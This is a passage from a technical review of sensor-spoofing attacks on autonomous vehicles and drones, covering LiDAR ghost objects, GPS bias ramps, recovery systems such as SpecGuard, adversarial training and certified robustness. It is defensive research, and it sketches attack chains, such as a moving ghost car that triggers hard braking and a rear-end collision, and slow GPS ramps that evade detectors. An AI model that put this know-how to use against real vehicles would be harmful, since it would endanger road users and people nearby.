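The count overstates the difficulty because training doesn't need every point on the grid. A neural network that can handle biases of 10 and 20 metres may also handle 15. Random sampling would take even less computation, but Dash and colleagues object that it rarely produces attacks that build up slowly or strike at vulnerable moments, such as the end of take-off. A learned attacker can search for those, but it is optimised for reward and may rarely try attacks that earn little. Training may therefore leave large parts of the grid uncovered even when the listed ranges look broad.

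### From a false object to a collision

The attacks so far change a measurement of something that exists, but an attacker can also change which objects the vehicle detects. A LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to build a cloud of points representing nearby surfaces. A spoofer's laser can add points that resemble a car or a wall, or disrupt the genuine points so that a real object disappears. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments that removed almost all points across 80 degrees of a LiDAR's view.

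A false object does not automatically cause an accident. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues draw a graph for each attack, showing which error leads to the next and under what conditions. One example starts with a LiDAR spoofer that creates a ghost car.

The simplest route to an emergency stop would be a ghost directly in front of the vehicle. But creating an object less than 5 metres away remains difficult with modern sensors and detectors. Zhang and colleagues consider a moving ghost at medium range more feasible:

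1. The false points lead the detection software to report a vehicle. If the system also uses a camera, the LiDAR evidence has to outweigh the camera's.
2. The tracking software links detections over time. It can bridge short gaps, so the attack need not succeed in every frame.
3. The prediction software extends the ghost's apparent motion into the future. A ghost in the next lane, 30 metres ahead and drifting sideways at 1 m/s, may be in the vehicle's own lane three seconds later.
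4. The planning software treats this as an imminent collision and brakes hard.

Their chain ends with the braking, which causes a collision only if the vehicle behind is following too closely. If both vehicles are travelling at 15 m/s and can brake equally hard, and the driver behind takes one second to react, that driver needs a gap of at least 15 metres. With a gap of 10 metres, the vehicles collide even though the road ahead was clear.

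The graph records structured expert judgement and does not measure how often this happens. For each graph, two specialists worked separately and then reconciled their versions. The analysis also assumes separate software for detection, tracking, prediction and planning, so it does not cover driving systems that turn sensor data directly into commands.

### Shifting the vehicle on its own map

LiDAR spoofing can also make a vehicle miscalculate its position, even if the attacker doesn't interfere with the GPS signal. Many self-driving vehicles locate themselves by scan matching, which lines up the latest LiDAR points with a map or with earlier scans. If the attacker changes enough points, the best match may give the wrong position.

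Nagata and colleagues tested this in 2025 on a real ground vehicle with a real spoofing device, using three popular localisation programs. The table gives the position errors in metres.

| Attack | KISS-ICP | A-LOAM | hdl_localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing points | 8.38 | 6.13 | 4.22 |
| Adding points | 4.78 | 4.08 | 2.78 |

Their headline result, errors above 4.2 metres for all three programs, is true only for the removal attack. The smallest error in the table is still far too large for safe driving. Nagata and colleagues cite thresholds of 0.29 metres on a local road and 0.74 metres on a highway, at which a car touches the lane line.

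Adding points was usually more damaging in simulation, but on real equipment the spoofer could add them to only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 layers. Training based only on the simulations would therefore have put too much emphasis on attacks that add points.

The experiment's setup favoured the attacker. The vehicle located itself by LiDAR alone, without GPS or motion sensors, and the researchers limited the LiDAR's range to 50 metres, which removed distant landmarks. The reported errors are in the vehicle's estimated path and don't measure how far a controller drove off course. In the simulations, removing points caused average errors of less than half a metre where useful landmarks lay in many directions, and 1.3 to 8.8 metres in the most vulnerable places.

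*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) weakened two of these reservations. It presents an attack designed for places with many landmarks, such as city streets and building interiors. In a real-world demonstration, the attack disrupted FAST-LIO2, a program that combines LiDAR with motion sensors, while the older attacks had no effect on it. The 2025 paper had suggested combining sensors in this way as a possible defence.

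Motion sensors can still help if the vehicle uses them as an independent check. Nagata and colleagues propose comparing the movement estimated from LiDAR with that estimated from inertial sensors. If the two differ too much, the vehicle discards the LiDAR position and navigates by the inertial sensors until the attack ends. This defence detected the errors caused by spoofing with over 90% accuracy. However, inertial navigation drifts, so it can replace LiDAR only for a limited time, and the check works only if the attacker does not also interfere with the inertial sensors.

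### Altered camera images

*Cyberattack Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Systems* (2025) tests how a learned driving model responds to false images in the CARLA simulator. The model converts camera images and depth readings directly into vehicle commands. One attack turned 80% of the camera's pixels black or white. Under this attack, the car weaved across lanes but finished its route in one run, and crashed into a roadside fence in another. A second attack changed the apparent distance of random patches in the depth image.

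The researchers added filters for each sensor and a detector trained on normal images, but did not retrain the controller. The detector identified more than 95% of attacks. Even with the filters running, attacks on the camera and depth sensor caused trajectory drift of 30–45%.

These results are weak evidence of how the driver would handle subtler camera spoofing, because an image with four fifths of its pixels destroyed looks more like the output of a broken camera than a scene with one convincing false object in it. The experiments also added phantom objects to the LiDAR data, but the driver did not use LiDAR to make decisions, so this did not test how it would react to a phantom car.

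### What the controllers have not practised

None of the controllers in the first table trained on false LiDAR objects, missing objects or altered camera images. The camera and radar that Ferdowsi and colleagues simulate supply only the leader's speed, so the attacker cannot remove the leader from the sensor data.

The left-turn controllers receive data on one vehicle in each of six directions. A ghost car directly ahead would replace the real car in that position, greatly changing four of the 26 numbers the controller receives and leaving the other 22 unchanged. Training exposed the controllers to small changes in all 26. Both systems limit how much the controller's action may change under small errors, but this does not guarantee protection against one large, consistent error.

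Dash and colleagues exclude LiDAR spoofing, radar spoofing and projected camera images from the SpecGuard study, saying that these attacks target driver-assistance and object-detection systems in cars. That is reasonable for a drone following GPS waypoints over open ground, but their drones and rovers also have to avoid obstacles. They describe using rangefinders for this, which may be ultrasonic, infrared or LiDAR, yet none of the six sensors they attack is a rangefinder. The training therefore covers obstacle avoidance when the controller's position estimate is unreliable, but not when its data about the obstacles' locations is false.

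The optical flow attacks in SpecGuard and ARMOR come closest to camera spoofing, but they change a measurement of the drone's own motion and cannot hide a tree or add a fake one.

Map localisation is a partial exception, because a LiDAR attack may reach the controller simply as a wrong position. Errors of 2.8 to 8.4 metres fall within the GPS ranges of both SpecGuard and ARMOR. But a bad scan match also rotates the vehicle on its map. In the most vulnerable places that Nagata and colleagues simulated, the average orientation error ranged from 4 to 55 degrees. A single LiDAR attack can therefore falsify position and heading together, much like simultaneous attacks on GPS and the magnetometer, and training on one false sensor at a time does not cover that combination.

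The recent studies described so far have not closed this gap. IGCARL, CARRL and ARMOR, all from 2025 or 2026, train on numerical readings. The 2025 camera experiments and Xiong and Chang's 2026 work with delayed images attack what a learned driver perceives, but they test drivers that are already trained instead of training new ones on the attacks.

Part of the reason may be the amount of computation required. Training on false scans would mean simulating camera and LiDAR data and running the perception software at every step. The camera in the CARLA experiments produces 800 × 600 pixels in three colours, or 1.44 million numbers per image, compared with 26 in the left-turn studies. The LiDAR in the CARLA experiments produces about 60,000 points per rotation.

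Adding ghost cars directly to the list of vehicles that the controller receives, or deleting real ones, would take less work. The false entries would have to behave like those that get past a real vehicle's tracker, lasting for several time steps and moving plausibly.

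## Correcting the sensor readings before training: SpecGuard

SpecGuard shrinks the errors that reach the controller, so the controller doesn't have to train on every possible attack. After an alarm, it replaces the compromised sensor's readings with an estimate, so a GPS bias of up to 50 metres becomes an estimation error of perhaps a few metres. Dash and colleagues then train the controller against that residual error. On the grid described earlier, this cuts the number of possible GPS biases from 9,261 to 27, if the residual error never exceeds 5 metres on any axis.

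### From alarm to command

An attack detector starts the process. Like the outlier test described earlier, it measures the gap between the prediction and the sensor data. It also keeps a running total of these gaps, so either many small gaps or one large one can trigger the alarm.

The system then has to find the false sensor. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, describe how their earlier system, DeLorean, does this. They measure how much each part of the state, such as position along one axis, normally changes between consecutive records on attack-free journeys. The threshold is the median change plus three standard deviations, which comes to 3.4 metres for one horizontal axis on one of their drones. If two changes within the last four records exceed the threshold, DeLorean identifies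 the sensor that supplies that part of the state as the false one.

The third step, state reconstruction, needs a record of the vehicle's state from before the attack. DeLorean saves the states in consecutive windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds, depending on the vehicle. When the alarm sounds, it throws away the current window and starts from the last state in the previous one. A model of the vehicle, fitted to earlier journeys, then calculates where the commands sent since that moment should have taken it:

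next state = f(current state, command)

Suppose the last trusted record puts a drone 100 metres along its route, and the alarm sounds six seconds later. If the commands since then should have moved it at 5 m/s, the reconstructed position is 130 metres, whatever the GPS reading. DeLorean replaces only the parts of the state that depend on the false sensor and keeps the rest. In simulated attacks on one sensor, this lengthened missions by 2.4%, compared with 14.5% for a method that stopped using any sensors. Using trusted history also avoids the limit described earlier on recovering the true state, because the proof of that limit assumes that the vehicle's starting point is unknown.

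Finally, SpecGuard's learned controller receives the reconstructed position, velocity, acceleration and orientation. It chooses one of six moves (forward, back, left, right, up or down), which the autopilot converts into motor commands. Once the detector indicates that the attack has ended, the original controller takes over again.

### How accurate the estimate is

Dash and colleagues compared state reconstruction with two alternatives in ten simulated missions with overt attacks on GPS and the gyroscope. The mean squared position error was 3.25 with reconstruction, 10.33 with a neural network that filters the readings, and 18.91 with ordinary sensor fusion. The paper doesn't give units, but if these are square metres, the typical errors are about 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3 metres. The improvement is still clear, but smaller than the squared errors make it look.

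The training argument requires a small maximum error, which an average error of 1.8 metres does not establish. The estimate also gets worse over time, because nothing corrects the model's mistakes about the replaced quantities. If the reconstructed velocity stays wrong by 0.2 m/s, the position is wrong by 3 metres after 15 seconds and 6 metres after 30.

A slow attack can also contaminate the trusted history. Stealthy GPS attacks went undetected for up to about 15 to 18 seconds, so Dash and colleagues made each window slightly longer than this to detect an attack within a single window. But an attack can start in one window and trigger the alarm in the next. This happened in one of their simulations, which used 15.5-second windows. A growing bias began 10 seconds into the flight and the alarm came at 25 seconds, so the supposedly clean window contained more than five seconds of false readings.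 The drone had drifted 3.28 metres by the time of the alarm, but it still recovered. Starting the prediction from the beginning of the previous window would avoid the problem, but the model would sometimes have to predict about 31 seconds ahead.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks* (Gupta and Yang, 2018) trains the correction and leaves the controller fixed. In a simulation of a pendulum balanced on a cart, an attacker learned to falsify the reading of the pendulum's angle while an estimator learned to correct the reading before it reached the controller. Gupta and Yang tested error limits of about 0.9, 1.8 and 3.6 degrees. The estimator restored nearly the full reward when the errors were small but failed when they were large. This is a reason to discard a badly falsified reading, as SpecGuard does, instead of repairing it.

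### Training on rules, then on attacks

The first phase of SpecGuard's training contains no attacks. The controller learns to obey 12 mission rules taken from common autopilot software, such as keeping 5 metres from obstacles, flying between 10 and 20 metres high and reaching each waypoint in time. Dash and colleagues write the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold always or at some point within a time limit. Each rule becomes a score, and the reward is the sum of the scores. The score for distance d from an obstacle is

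2 / (1 + e^(−k(d − 5))) − 1 when d is below 5 metres, and 1 when it is above

With k = 1, the score is −0.46 at 4 metres and −0.91 at 2 metres, so the controller can tell a slight violation from a serious one. In 500 simulated missions without attacks, controllers trained on these graded scores broke no rules. Controllers trained on a simple pass or fail for each rule committed about 25% of the possible violations. (The printed formulas for landing speed, take-off speed and circling radius reward breaking the rule. They are presumably misprints, given the lack of violations.)

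The second phase adds the attack agent, a second learner. It receives the vehicle's state, SpecGuard's actions, the biases it has already injected and the duration of its last attack. It chooses which sensor to attack, how large a bias to add and how long to continue. Its reward is

α × disruption + β × stealth + γ × complexity

where disruption depends on the size of the bias, stealth on how long the attack goes undetected, and complexity on whether it strikes at a risky moment. The designer sets the three weights.

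Dash and colleagues describe the game as zero-sum, and in their algorithm the controller does minimize the same measure of disruption that the attacker maximizes. But their reward formula makes the game general-sum, because an attack that goes unnoticed and does no harm rewards the attacker without penalizing the controller. They also write that both sides train simultaneously, but their algorithm alternates between them.

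Reconstruction also changes what the attacker can usefully learn. Once the system has identified GPS as false and stopped using it, a 50-metre bias does no more damage than a 10-metre one. The attacker can still do harm before the alarm, or prolong the attack so that the estimate drifts. A good attacker should therefore favour delaying the alarm and prolonging the attack over increasing the bias, but Dash and colleagues don't report which attacks their attacker learned. Training stops when both sides' average rewards level off. They take this as a sign that both have found optimal strategies, but it could also mean that the attacker has stopped improving before finding one.

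### Always in control, or only after an alarm

Dash and colleagues built two versions of SpecGuard. One replaces the vehicle's normal controller and drives all the time, while the other takes over only after an alarm. The always-on version needed about 40,000 training steps, or 20 hours, before its reward levelled off. The alarm-activated version, which doesn't have to learn ordinary driving, needed 10,000 steps and 5 hours.

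The alarm-activated version also broke slightly fewer rules, and after an alarm it returned the vehicle to full compliance three times as fast. That comparison leaves out the time before the alarm, when an always-on controller might already have been limiting the damage. An always-on controller also still needs a detector to determine when to start reconstruction and which readings to replace. Dash and colleagues used the alarm-activated version for the rest of their experiments.

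### Results in simulation and on real vehicles

Each attack is meant to cause certain rule violations, and the violation rate is the share of these that happened. A recovery succeeds if the vehicle finishes within 5 metres of its goal without crashing or stalling. The table gives the violation rate and the recovery success rate in per cent for the simulated vehicles.

| System | Violations, overt | Violations, stealthy | Recovery, overt | Recovery, stealthy |
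|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100 | 100 | Not reported | Not reported |
| DeLorean | About 66 | 69.5 | About 46 | 43 |
| SpecGuard, always on | 14.8 | 18.66 | Not reported | Not reported |
| SpecGuard, after an alarm | 13.5 | 14.83 | 92.1 | 90.41 |

SpecGuard also did much better than four other recovery methods. One of them comes from *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, by Choi, Kate and colleagues, and runs a predictive model as a software backup for each physical sensor. That method recovered 35% of missions under stealthy attacks.

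These rates depend heavily on the test. In its own simulations, DeLorean recovered every mission in which one sensor was attacked, but with a 10-metre margin and no obstacles. The SpecGuard tests used a 5-metre margin and included obstacles, and 81% of DeLorean's failures in them ended in a collision. SpecGuard's training also rewarded it for following the same rules used in the test, an advantage the older methods lacked.

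Vehicles using SpecGuard had no collisions even when recovery failed. In one failure, a drone landed 7 metres from its goal because two obstacles stood nearby, and in another, a rover stopped 8.2 metres short for the same reason. The vehicle had to stay 5 metres from obstacles and finish within 5 metres of its goal. These requirements can conflict, so some of the failures may have little to do with how the controller handled false readings.

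The results for individual sensors are probably worse than they look. Dash and colleagues report violation rates of at most 3.33% for each of the six sensors, but six such rates cannot average to the overall rate of 13.5%. Each figure is probably that sensor's contribution to the overall rate. If the attacks were spread evenly across the sensors, a contribution of 3.33% would mean that 20% of the attacks on that sensor caused the intended violation.

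Moving the vehicle to unfamiliar surroundings made little difference. A controller trained in suburbs and tested among high-rise buildings had violation rates of 14.6% under overt attacks and 16.7% under stealthy ones.

Dash and colleagues then ran 20 missions on each of two real vehicles, half with overt attacks and half with stealthy ones. The drone recovered in 90% of its missions and the rover in all of them, with violation rates of 10% and 5%. These rates match the simulations, but with only 20 missions, the drone's true recovery rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Neither vehicle collided with anything in the 40 missions, which is encouraging, but a true collision rate of 7% would still produce that result about one time in twenty. SpecGuard added about 15% to the processor time on the drone and 14% on the rover.

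### Which part does the work

Dash and colleagues tested whether SpecGuard needs both of its main parts by removing one at a time and flying 1,200 simulated missions with each reduced version. Reconstruction with the vehicle's original controller left 60.4% of violations and recovered 45.8% of missions. In one GPS attack, the drone failed to hold its altitude and crashed, which they attribute to the original controller's tendency to overcompensate. Adversarial training without reconstruction left 67.9% of violations and recovered about half as many missions as the full system.

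The two parts work much better together than separately. If each removed the same fraction of violations with or without the other, the combination would leave about 41% (0.604 × 0.679). The full system left 13.5%. This supports the idea that a learned controller works best once reconstruction has reduced the errors it receives.

Replacing the learned controller with the original one does not show how much adversarial training contributes, because it removes the rule-based reward and both phases of training at once. The evaluation lacks a test of a controller that has completed only the first phase and then receives reconstructed readings during an attack. If that controller did nearly as well as the full system, the attack agent would be adding little. Dash and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could run this test.

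The version without reconstruction raises a similar problem. It lacked reconstruction in both training and testing, so its poor results may come from worse readings during the attack, weaker training, or both. Giving this controller reconstructed readings during testing would separate the two explanations. The experiment also doesn't show whether much longer training on the raw attacks would have closed the gap.

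### Alarms, injected attacks and two false sensors

SpecGuard's results include the effects of any late alarms or wrongly identified sensors, but Dash and colleagues did not measure those errors separately. DeLorean's experiments, which used the same detector, give some idea of them. The detector raised false alarms in three of 20 simulated flights without attacks in a moderate wind, and the check for a false sensor reduced unnecessary recoveries to one flight. During attacks, the check identified the right sensors in 95% of cases on average, and in every case when only one or two were false.

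False alarms are less serious than missing or late ones. Dash and colleagues deliberately triggered false alarms in the attack-free tests of the alarm-activated version, and it still broke no rules. If an alarm is missing or late, the original controller keeps acting on false readings. Slow attacks may also be harder to trace to a sensor. A GPS bias that grows by 3 metres in 15 seconds adds only 2 centimetres every tenth of a second, far below the 3.4-metre threshold for a suspicious change. DeLorean's published identification rates do not separate slow attacks from sudden ones.

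Software supplied the false readings even on the real vehicles, so those tests show only that SpecGuard can run on a small onboard processor and steer a vehicle outside simulation. They did not test how a GPS receiver behaves while a spoofer is taking it over, or whether sound aimed at a gyroscope would also disturb the accelerometer.

SpecGuard's threat model covers attacks on one sensor at a time, because interfering with several sensors on a moving vehicle is difficult, though possible in principle. In the DeLorean paper, Dash and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers used sound and magnetic signals to attack a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer together. When the SpecGuard team falsified GPS and gyroscope readings simultaneously in 600 simulated missions, the violation rate rose to 24%. The reconstruction may have been less accurate with both position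 and orientation missing, or the controller may have been unprepared for errors in both, but the experiment does not distinguish between these causes.

### Later work on the combination

Later systems have adopted parts of SpecGuard's design, but none of those described here trains a controller on reconstructed readings against a learned attacker. ARMOR, a 2025 drone controller from the same group, uses neither an attacker during training nor explicit reconstruction, and Dash and colleagues do not compare it with SpecGuard.

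The closest counterpart for cars is TRACER, by Yang and colleagues, which combines an alarm, reconstruction and a learned recovery controller. The alarm calculates how strongly the car's acceleration should respond to its gap, speed and relative speed, and sounds when any of these responses leaves the range found in normal driving. It detected all 60 simulated attacks, taking less than a tenth of a second for five of the six types. The sixth type, which froze the speed reading at its current value, took 8.7 seconds on average to detect because the frozen value remained plausible while traffic was steady.

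TRACER trains on random noise instead of deliberate attacks. It also reconstructs the state from the last eight observations, which cover only 0.8 seconds, so soon after an attack begins, all eight are spoofed. Its equations for the recovered gap use the leader's actual speed, which a real car might not have if the attack falsified its data about the leader. For these reasons, TRACER's small errors in simulation are weak evidence for SpecGuard's approach.

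*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) addresses the step between alarm and recovery. It combines probabilistic interpretation of alarms with active learning to work out which sensors to trust. On a simulated pole-balancing task, this method substantially outperformed existing estimators, especially in long attacks and attacks on several sensors, where methods that rely on a Kalman filter's predictions got worse. DeLorean's reconstruction also relies on such predictions.

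*Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the drone's mission after an alarm. A model that processes text and images would use the camera feed to choose a safe place to land, such as an empty roof instead of a crowded one, and a conventional recovery controller would fly the drone there. The paper lists protecting that model against deliberately misleading inputs as an open problem.

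## What makes an attack unseen, and how to test for it

Dash and colleagues object that an adversarially trained controller can handle only the attack patterns it has encountered. Testing that claim requires defining what counts as a new attack, and there are at least six possible definitions. Suppose a drone's controller has trained on one kind of attack, a GPS ramp that begins while the drone is cruising and grows to 10 metres over 20 seconds. Each row of the table changes one thing about this attack.

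| What changes | Example of a test attack |
|---|---|
| Size | The ramp grows to 30 metres |
| Timing | The ramp begins during take-off |
| Pattern | The position jumps by 10 metres at once |
| Sensor | GPS is accurate, but the gyroscope reports a false rotation |
| Number of sensors | GPS and the gyroscope are false together |
| Attacker | A new learner, trained against the finished controller, chooses the biases |

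A tester can specify the first five changes before training begins, but the sixth depends on the controller that training produces. An adaptive attacker learns against the finished controller. It may find a sequence of biases that the training attacker never tried, even if it stays within 10 metres and falsifies only GPS. Because the controller no longer changes, the attacker can keep searching until it runs out of computing time.

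A new road, town or traffic density changes the situations the vehicle meets but not the attacks, so it doesn't test the controller against unseen attacks. SpecGuard's move from suburbs to high-rise buildings was a test of this kind. If a car trained in light traffic crashes in heavy traffic under a familiar attack, it may never have learned to drive in heavy traffic, so the tester should first run the new setting without an attack.

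### Why protection may not carry over

A controller trained on slow GPS drift does not learn to discount its gyroscope, because the gyroscope was right whenever it disagreed with the GPS during training.

Suppose the controller in effect blends two position estimates, one from GPS and one worked out from the gyroscope and accelerometer. Before adversarial training it gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and afterwards 0.1 and 0.9. A 10-metre GPS error now shifts the blend by 1 metre instead of 6. But if a false gyroscope reading puts the second estimate 10 metres out, the blend shifts by 9 metres instead of 4, so training has more than doubled the error this attack causes.

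Changes in timing and pattern can also defeat a controller. A controller with memory may learn the schedule of the training attacks. If every ramp begins after 10 seconds, it can learn to trust the first 10 seconds of GPS, and an attack during take-off then corrupts the readings it trusts most. If every bias grows steadily, it can learn to subtract a growing correction, which adds to the error once the bias reverses. The network's response to biases larger than any in training is a by-product of what it learned from smaller ones. When two sensors are false together, their readings may agree and lead the controller to disregard an accurate sensor.

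### What could carry over

Cross-checking sensors is the most promising candidate. If the wheels report 10 m/s, the GPS position should move about 10 metres every second. A false reading from either sensor can be detected if it breaks this relation, whatever its pattern. The relation doesn't show which sensor is wrong, so the controller also needs a third source, such as a camera.

Training encourages this general skill only if the spoofed sensor varies. If GPS is always the one spoofed, ignoring GPS may earn as much reward as checking it, and is probably easier to learn.

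Lower sensitivity could also carry over to unseen attacks. It protects against small biases of every pattern and timing, including those of an adaptive attacker, but slows the response to real changes. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) makes this trade-off explicit with a rule that scores each action by its worst-case value, minus a penalty for how widely its value varies across the possible true states. With a very large penalty, the vehicle always takes the least sensitive action, however badly it performs.

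### A controller built around one attacker

A dispute between two papers about a car-like robot shows how hard it is to judge transfer using published tests. Both papers are about attacks on the robot's commands, so neither is evidence about sensor spoofing, but the test-design problem is the same.

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Secure Robot Learning Framework for Cyber Attack Scheduling and Countermeasure*, started with a conventional path-following controller and trained ten attackers to add false amounts to its speed and steering commands. They chose one attacker and held it fixed while they trained another learner to add corrections. The robot executed the sum of the original command, the attack and the correction.

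Wang, Li and Shi (2025), in *Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, object that this controller is specific to the attacker it was trained against. They write that its performance against attacks with a different frequency, amplitude or pattern is unknown, and that Wu and colleagues do not discuss such cases.

The second part of the complaint is overstated. Wu and colleagues did test random attacks and attacks that depend on the robot's state, and they report that the controller works well under both. But they ran those tests in simulation and show only plotted paths, without error figures. Their comparison also shows that both kinds of attack do less damage than the learned one, so they are easier tests. On the real robot, they tested only the learned attack. *Secure Control Systems for Autonomous Quadrotors against Cyber-Attacks* (Belkadi, 2024) applied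 the same framework to a drone and also tested the secure controller in simulation under learned and random attacks.

The criticism about adaptive attackers still holds, because Wu and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the finished controller. Their proof that the path error shrinks over time doesn't resolve this, because its conditions concern how the robot moves under a particular attack. A different attack changes that motion, so the conditions would need to be checked again.

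Wang, Li and Shi did not run the missing test either. They trained a stealthier attacker against a conventional controller, and a standard detector caught only 7% to 15% of its attacks. This result shows that a learned attacker with another goal can behave quite differently, but not that it would defeat the controller they criticise.

### A sound test

Before training, the tester should set aside whole sensors and whole attack patterns for the test. A random split of the attacks is too easy, because it mostly tests whether the network can interpolate between familiar bias sizes. For a drone, training might use GPS ramps and magnetometer jumps, leaving oscillating biases and the gyroscope for the test.

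After training, the tester freezes the controller, along with any detector and its thresholds, and runs the held-out attacks. At first, each test should change only one property. If the sensor and the pattern both change, the tester can't tell from a crash which change mattered.

Then several new attackers train against the frozen controller. Demontis and colleagues characterise an attacker by its goal, its knowledge of the target and its capabilities, and the test should vary all three. One attacker might have full access to the network and try to cause collisions, while another knows only how the vehicle reacts and tries to push it off its route. If the system includes a detector, the attacker should lose reward for setting it off. Otherwise the test may measure only how well the detector catches attackers that haven't learned to avoid it.

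Testers should judge a controller by its collision rate under the attacker that causes the most collisions, since a real attacker would use the best attack it had. They should pick that attacker on one set of journeys and measure the collision rate on another, because the highest of many noisy rates is partly due to chance.

An attacker may fail to cause crashes only because it learned badly. One check is whether the same training procedure produces an attacker that defeats an unprotected controller. Also, when the bound increases, the search should start from the best attack found at the smaller bound. Otherwise, a larger bound can appear safer because the search went worse, as may have happened with IGCARL.

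The tester also trains a second controller on the held-out attack itself, to distinguish failed transfer from an impossible task. Suppose gyroscope attacks crash the original controller in 40% of journeys. If they crash the second controller in 38%, the sensor readings may not contain enough information for any controller to do much better. If they crash it in 3%, the readings did contain enough information, but the original controller had not learned to use it.

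Collisions can be rare, so measuring their rate takes many journeys. Even after 300 journeys without a collision, the true rate could plausibly be about 1%. The change in action, which is the difference between the controller's commands on true and false observations, can show a weakness sooner. But it is zero for a controller that always issues the same command, and that controller may still hit an obstacle. A low collision rate can also mislead, because a parked car rarely causes a collision. A useful report therefore gives the collision rate and the change in action, together with speed and the share of journeys completed.

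### How an average hides a failure

The collision rates in this table, in per cent, are invented. They compare three controllers for the same car under five attacks.

| Trained on | GPS ramp | GPS staircase | GPS jump | Wheel-speed bias | Gyroscope bias | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 60 | 55 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 47 |
| GPS ramp | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 65 | 16 |
| GPS ramp and gyroscope bias | 15 | 16 | 18 | 22 | 19 | 18 |

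The controller trained only on GPS ramps has the best average result of the three. It cuts collisions by two thirds and handles three attacks that were absent from its training. But it crashes in 65% of journeys when the gyroscope is spoofed, compared with 40% for the controller that never trained against an attack. An attacker who could choose among the five attacks would always spoof the gyroscope.

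The choice of attacks also favors this controller, because three of the five are on GPS. Averaging within each sensor first gives it about 25% and the third controller about 19%, which reverses their order, so neither average can replace the individual results.

### What a certificate guarantees

Certified robust reinforcement learning proves a limit on the harm from every attack within a stated bound, so nobody has to sample attacks to find the worst one. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) presents this as a way out of the cycle in which attackers adapt to each new defence.

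*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) introduced an early method called CARRL, which is unrelated to the left-turn system. It trains a Q-learning network on true readings and changes only how the vehicle picks an action afterwards. Like the worst-case rule that Venkatesh and colleagues tested, it considers every true state that could have produced the observation, here all those within ε of it. The program passes this range of states through the network and calculates a lower bound on each action's estimated value. The vehicle takes the action with the highest lower bound.

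In their simulation, a robot earned 1 for reaching its goal and −0.25 for hitting a pedestrian. Suppose that going straight has an estimated value of 0.9 at the observed state but could be worth as little as −0.1 somewhere in the range. Swerving has an estimated value of 0.7 at the observed state and is worth at least 0.5 everywhere in the range. An ordinary controller goes straight because it compares the values at the observed state, while the certified one compares the lowest values in the range and swerves.

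The 2020 version adds a certificate for each choice:

loss from not knowing the true state ≤ highest possible value of any action − lowest possible value of the chosen action

If swerving is worth at least 0.5, and neither going straight nor any other action could be worth more than 0.95, the robot loses at most 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 by swerving. This limits the estimated value lost in one decision, but does not directly limit collisions. The proof assumes that the network has learned the values correctly and that the attacker changes the inputs by no more than the set bound. It covers only the inputs that the designer lists as uncertain. In the pedestrian experiments, position was the only such input.

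Later methods certify whole journeys. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add fresh random noise to every observation, which partly drowns out the attacker's bias. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, state the resulting guarantee:

chance of scoring at least C under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − τ/σ)

Here p is the chance of scoring at least C with the noise but no attack, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. The attacker's budget τ limits the bias over the entire journey, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared biases at each step.

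If p is 99%, an attack with τ equal to σ cannot reduce the chance below 91%. The guarantee drops to 63% when τ is twice σ, and to 25% when it is three times σ. If a designer scores a journey 1 when it ends without a collision and 0 otherwise, the guarantee limits the collision rate itself. This proof doesn't need the network's value estimates to be correct.

Within its budget, the guarantee holds for every attack timing, every attack pattern, every combination of the sensors that receive noise, and every attacker, including an adaptive one. It therefore covers five of the six kinds of unseen attack, all except a larger bias.

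Other certificates cover different quantities. *CROP* (2021) can certify that the action at a given state stays the same within a certain radius, and its experiments include the video games Freeway and Pong. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calculates a minimum for the average total reward. Li and colleagues extend that approach to a score that also penalises variable results. In their experiments on standard control tasks and a machine-replacement problem, training the controller to avoid risk generally raised the certified minimum, but making the controller too cautious lowered it again.

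### Why a small bound says little about 50 metres

The pedestrian experiments used position attacks of up to 0.23 metres. Collisions fell as Lütjens and colleagues raised the ε that the robot guarded against, but when ε exceeded about 0.1, the robot ran away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal. They attribute this mainly to inaccurate value estimates for states far from the training data. They note that even with perfect estimates, a robot may stop or flee when every action could lead to a collision.

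A 50-metre GPS error is more than 200 times their largest attack. If the robot's true position could be anywhere within 50 metres, every heading might lead to a collision, and every action would have the same minimum value of −0.25. The certificate would still be correct, but it would rule nothing out, because it would allow a loss of up to 1.25, the full difference in reward between a collision and reaching the goal.

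Policy smoothing has the same problem. A 50-metre bias held for 100 steps uses a budget τ of 50 × √100 = 500 metres. With noise σ of 5 metres, τ/σ is 100 and the guaranteed chance of success is practically zero. To keep the guarantee at 91%, the designer would have to add noise of 500 metres to every GPS reading and still have a drone that succeeds 99% of the time. Even averaging all 100 readings would leave a typical error of 50 metres, so the drone would have to succeed with very little help from GPS.

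Better training does not close a gap of this size. Wang, Moore and colleagues report that certified scores drop rapidly to zero as the permitted attack grows. Their training method, which aims directly at a larger certified radius, at most about doubled the certified score of earlier methods.

A designer also cannot take the bound from a sensor's datasheet, because the datasheet covers only a receiver's errors on genuine signals. For ordinary noise, Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to two standard deviations of the measurement error, which covers about 95% of cases. They acknowledge that covering every case of unbounded noise would require an infinite ε.

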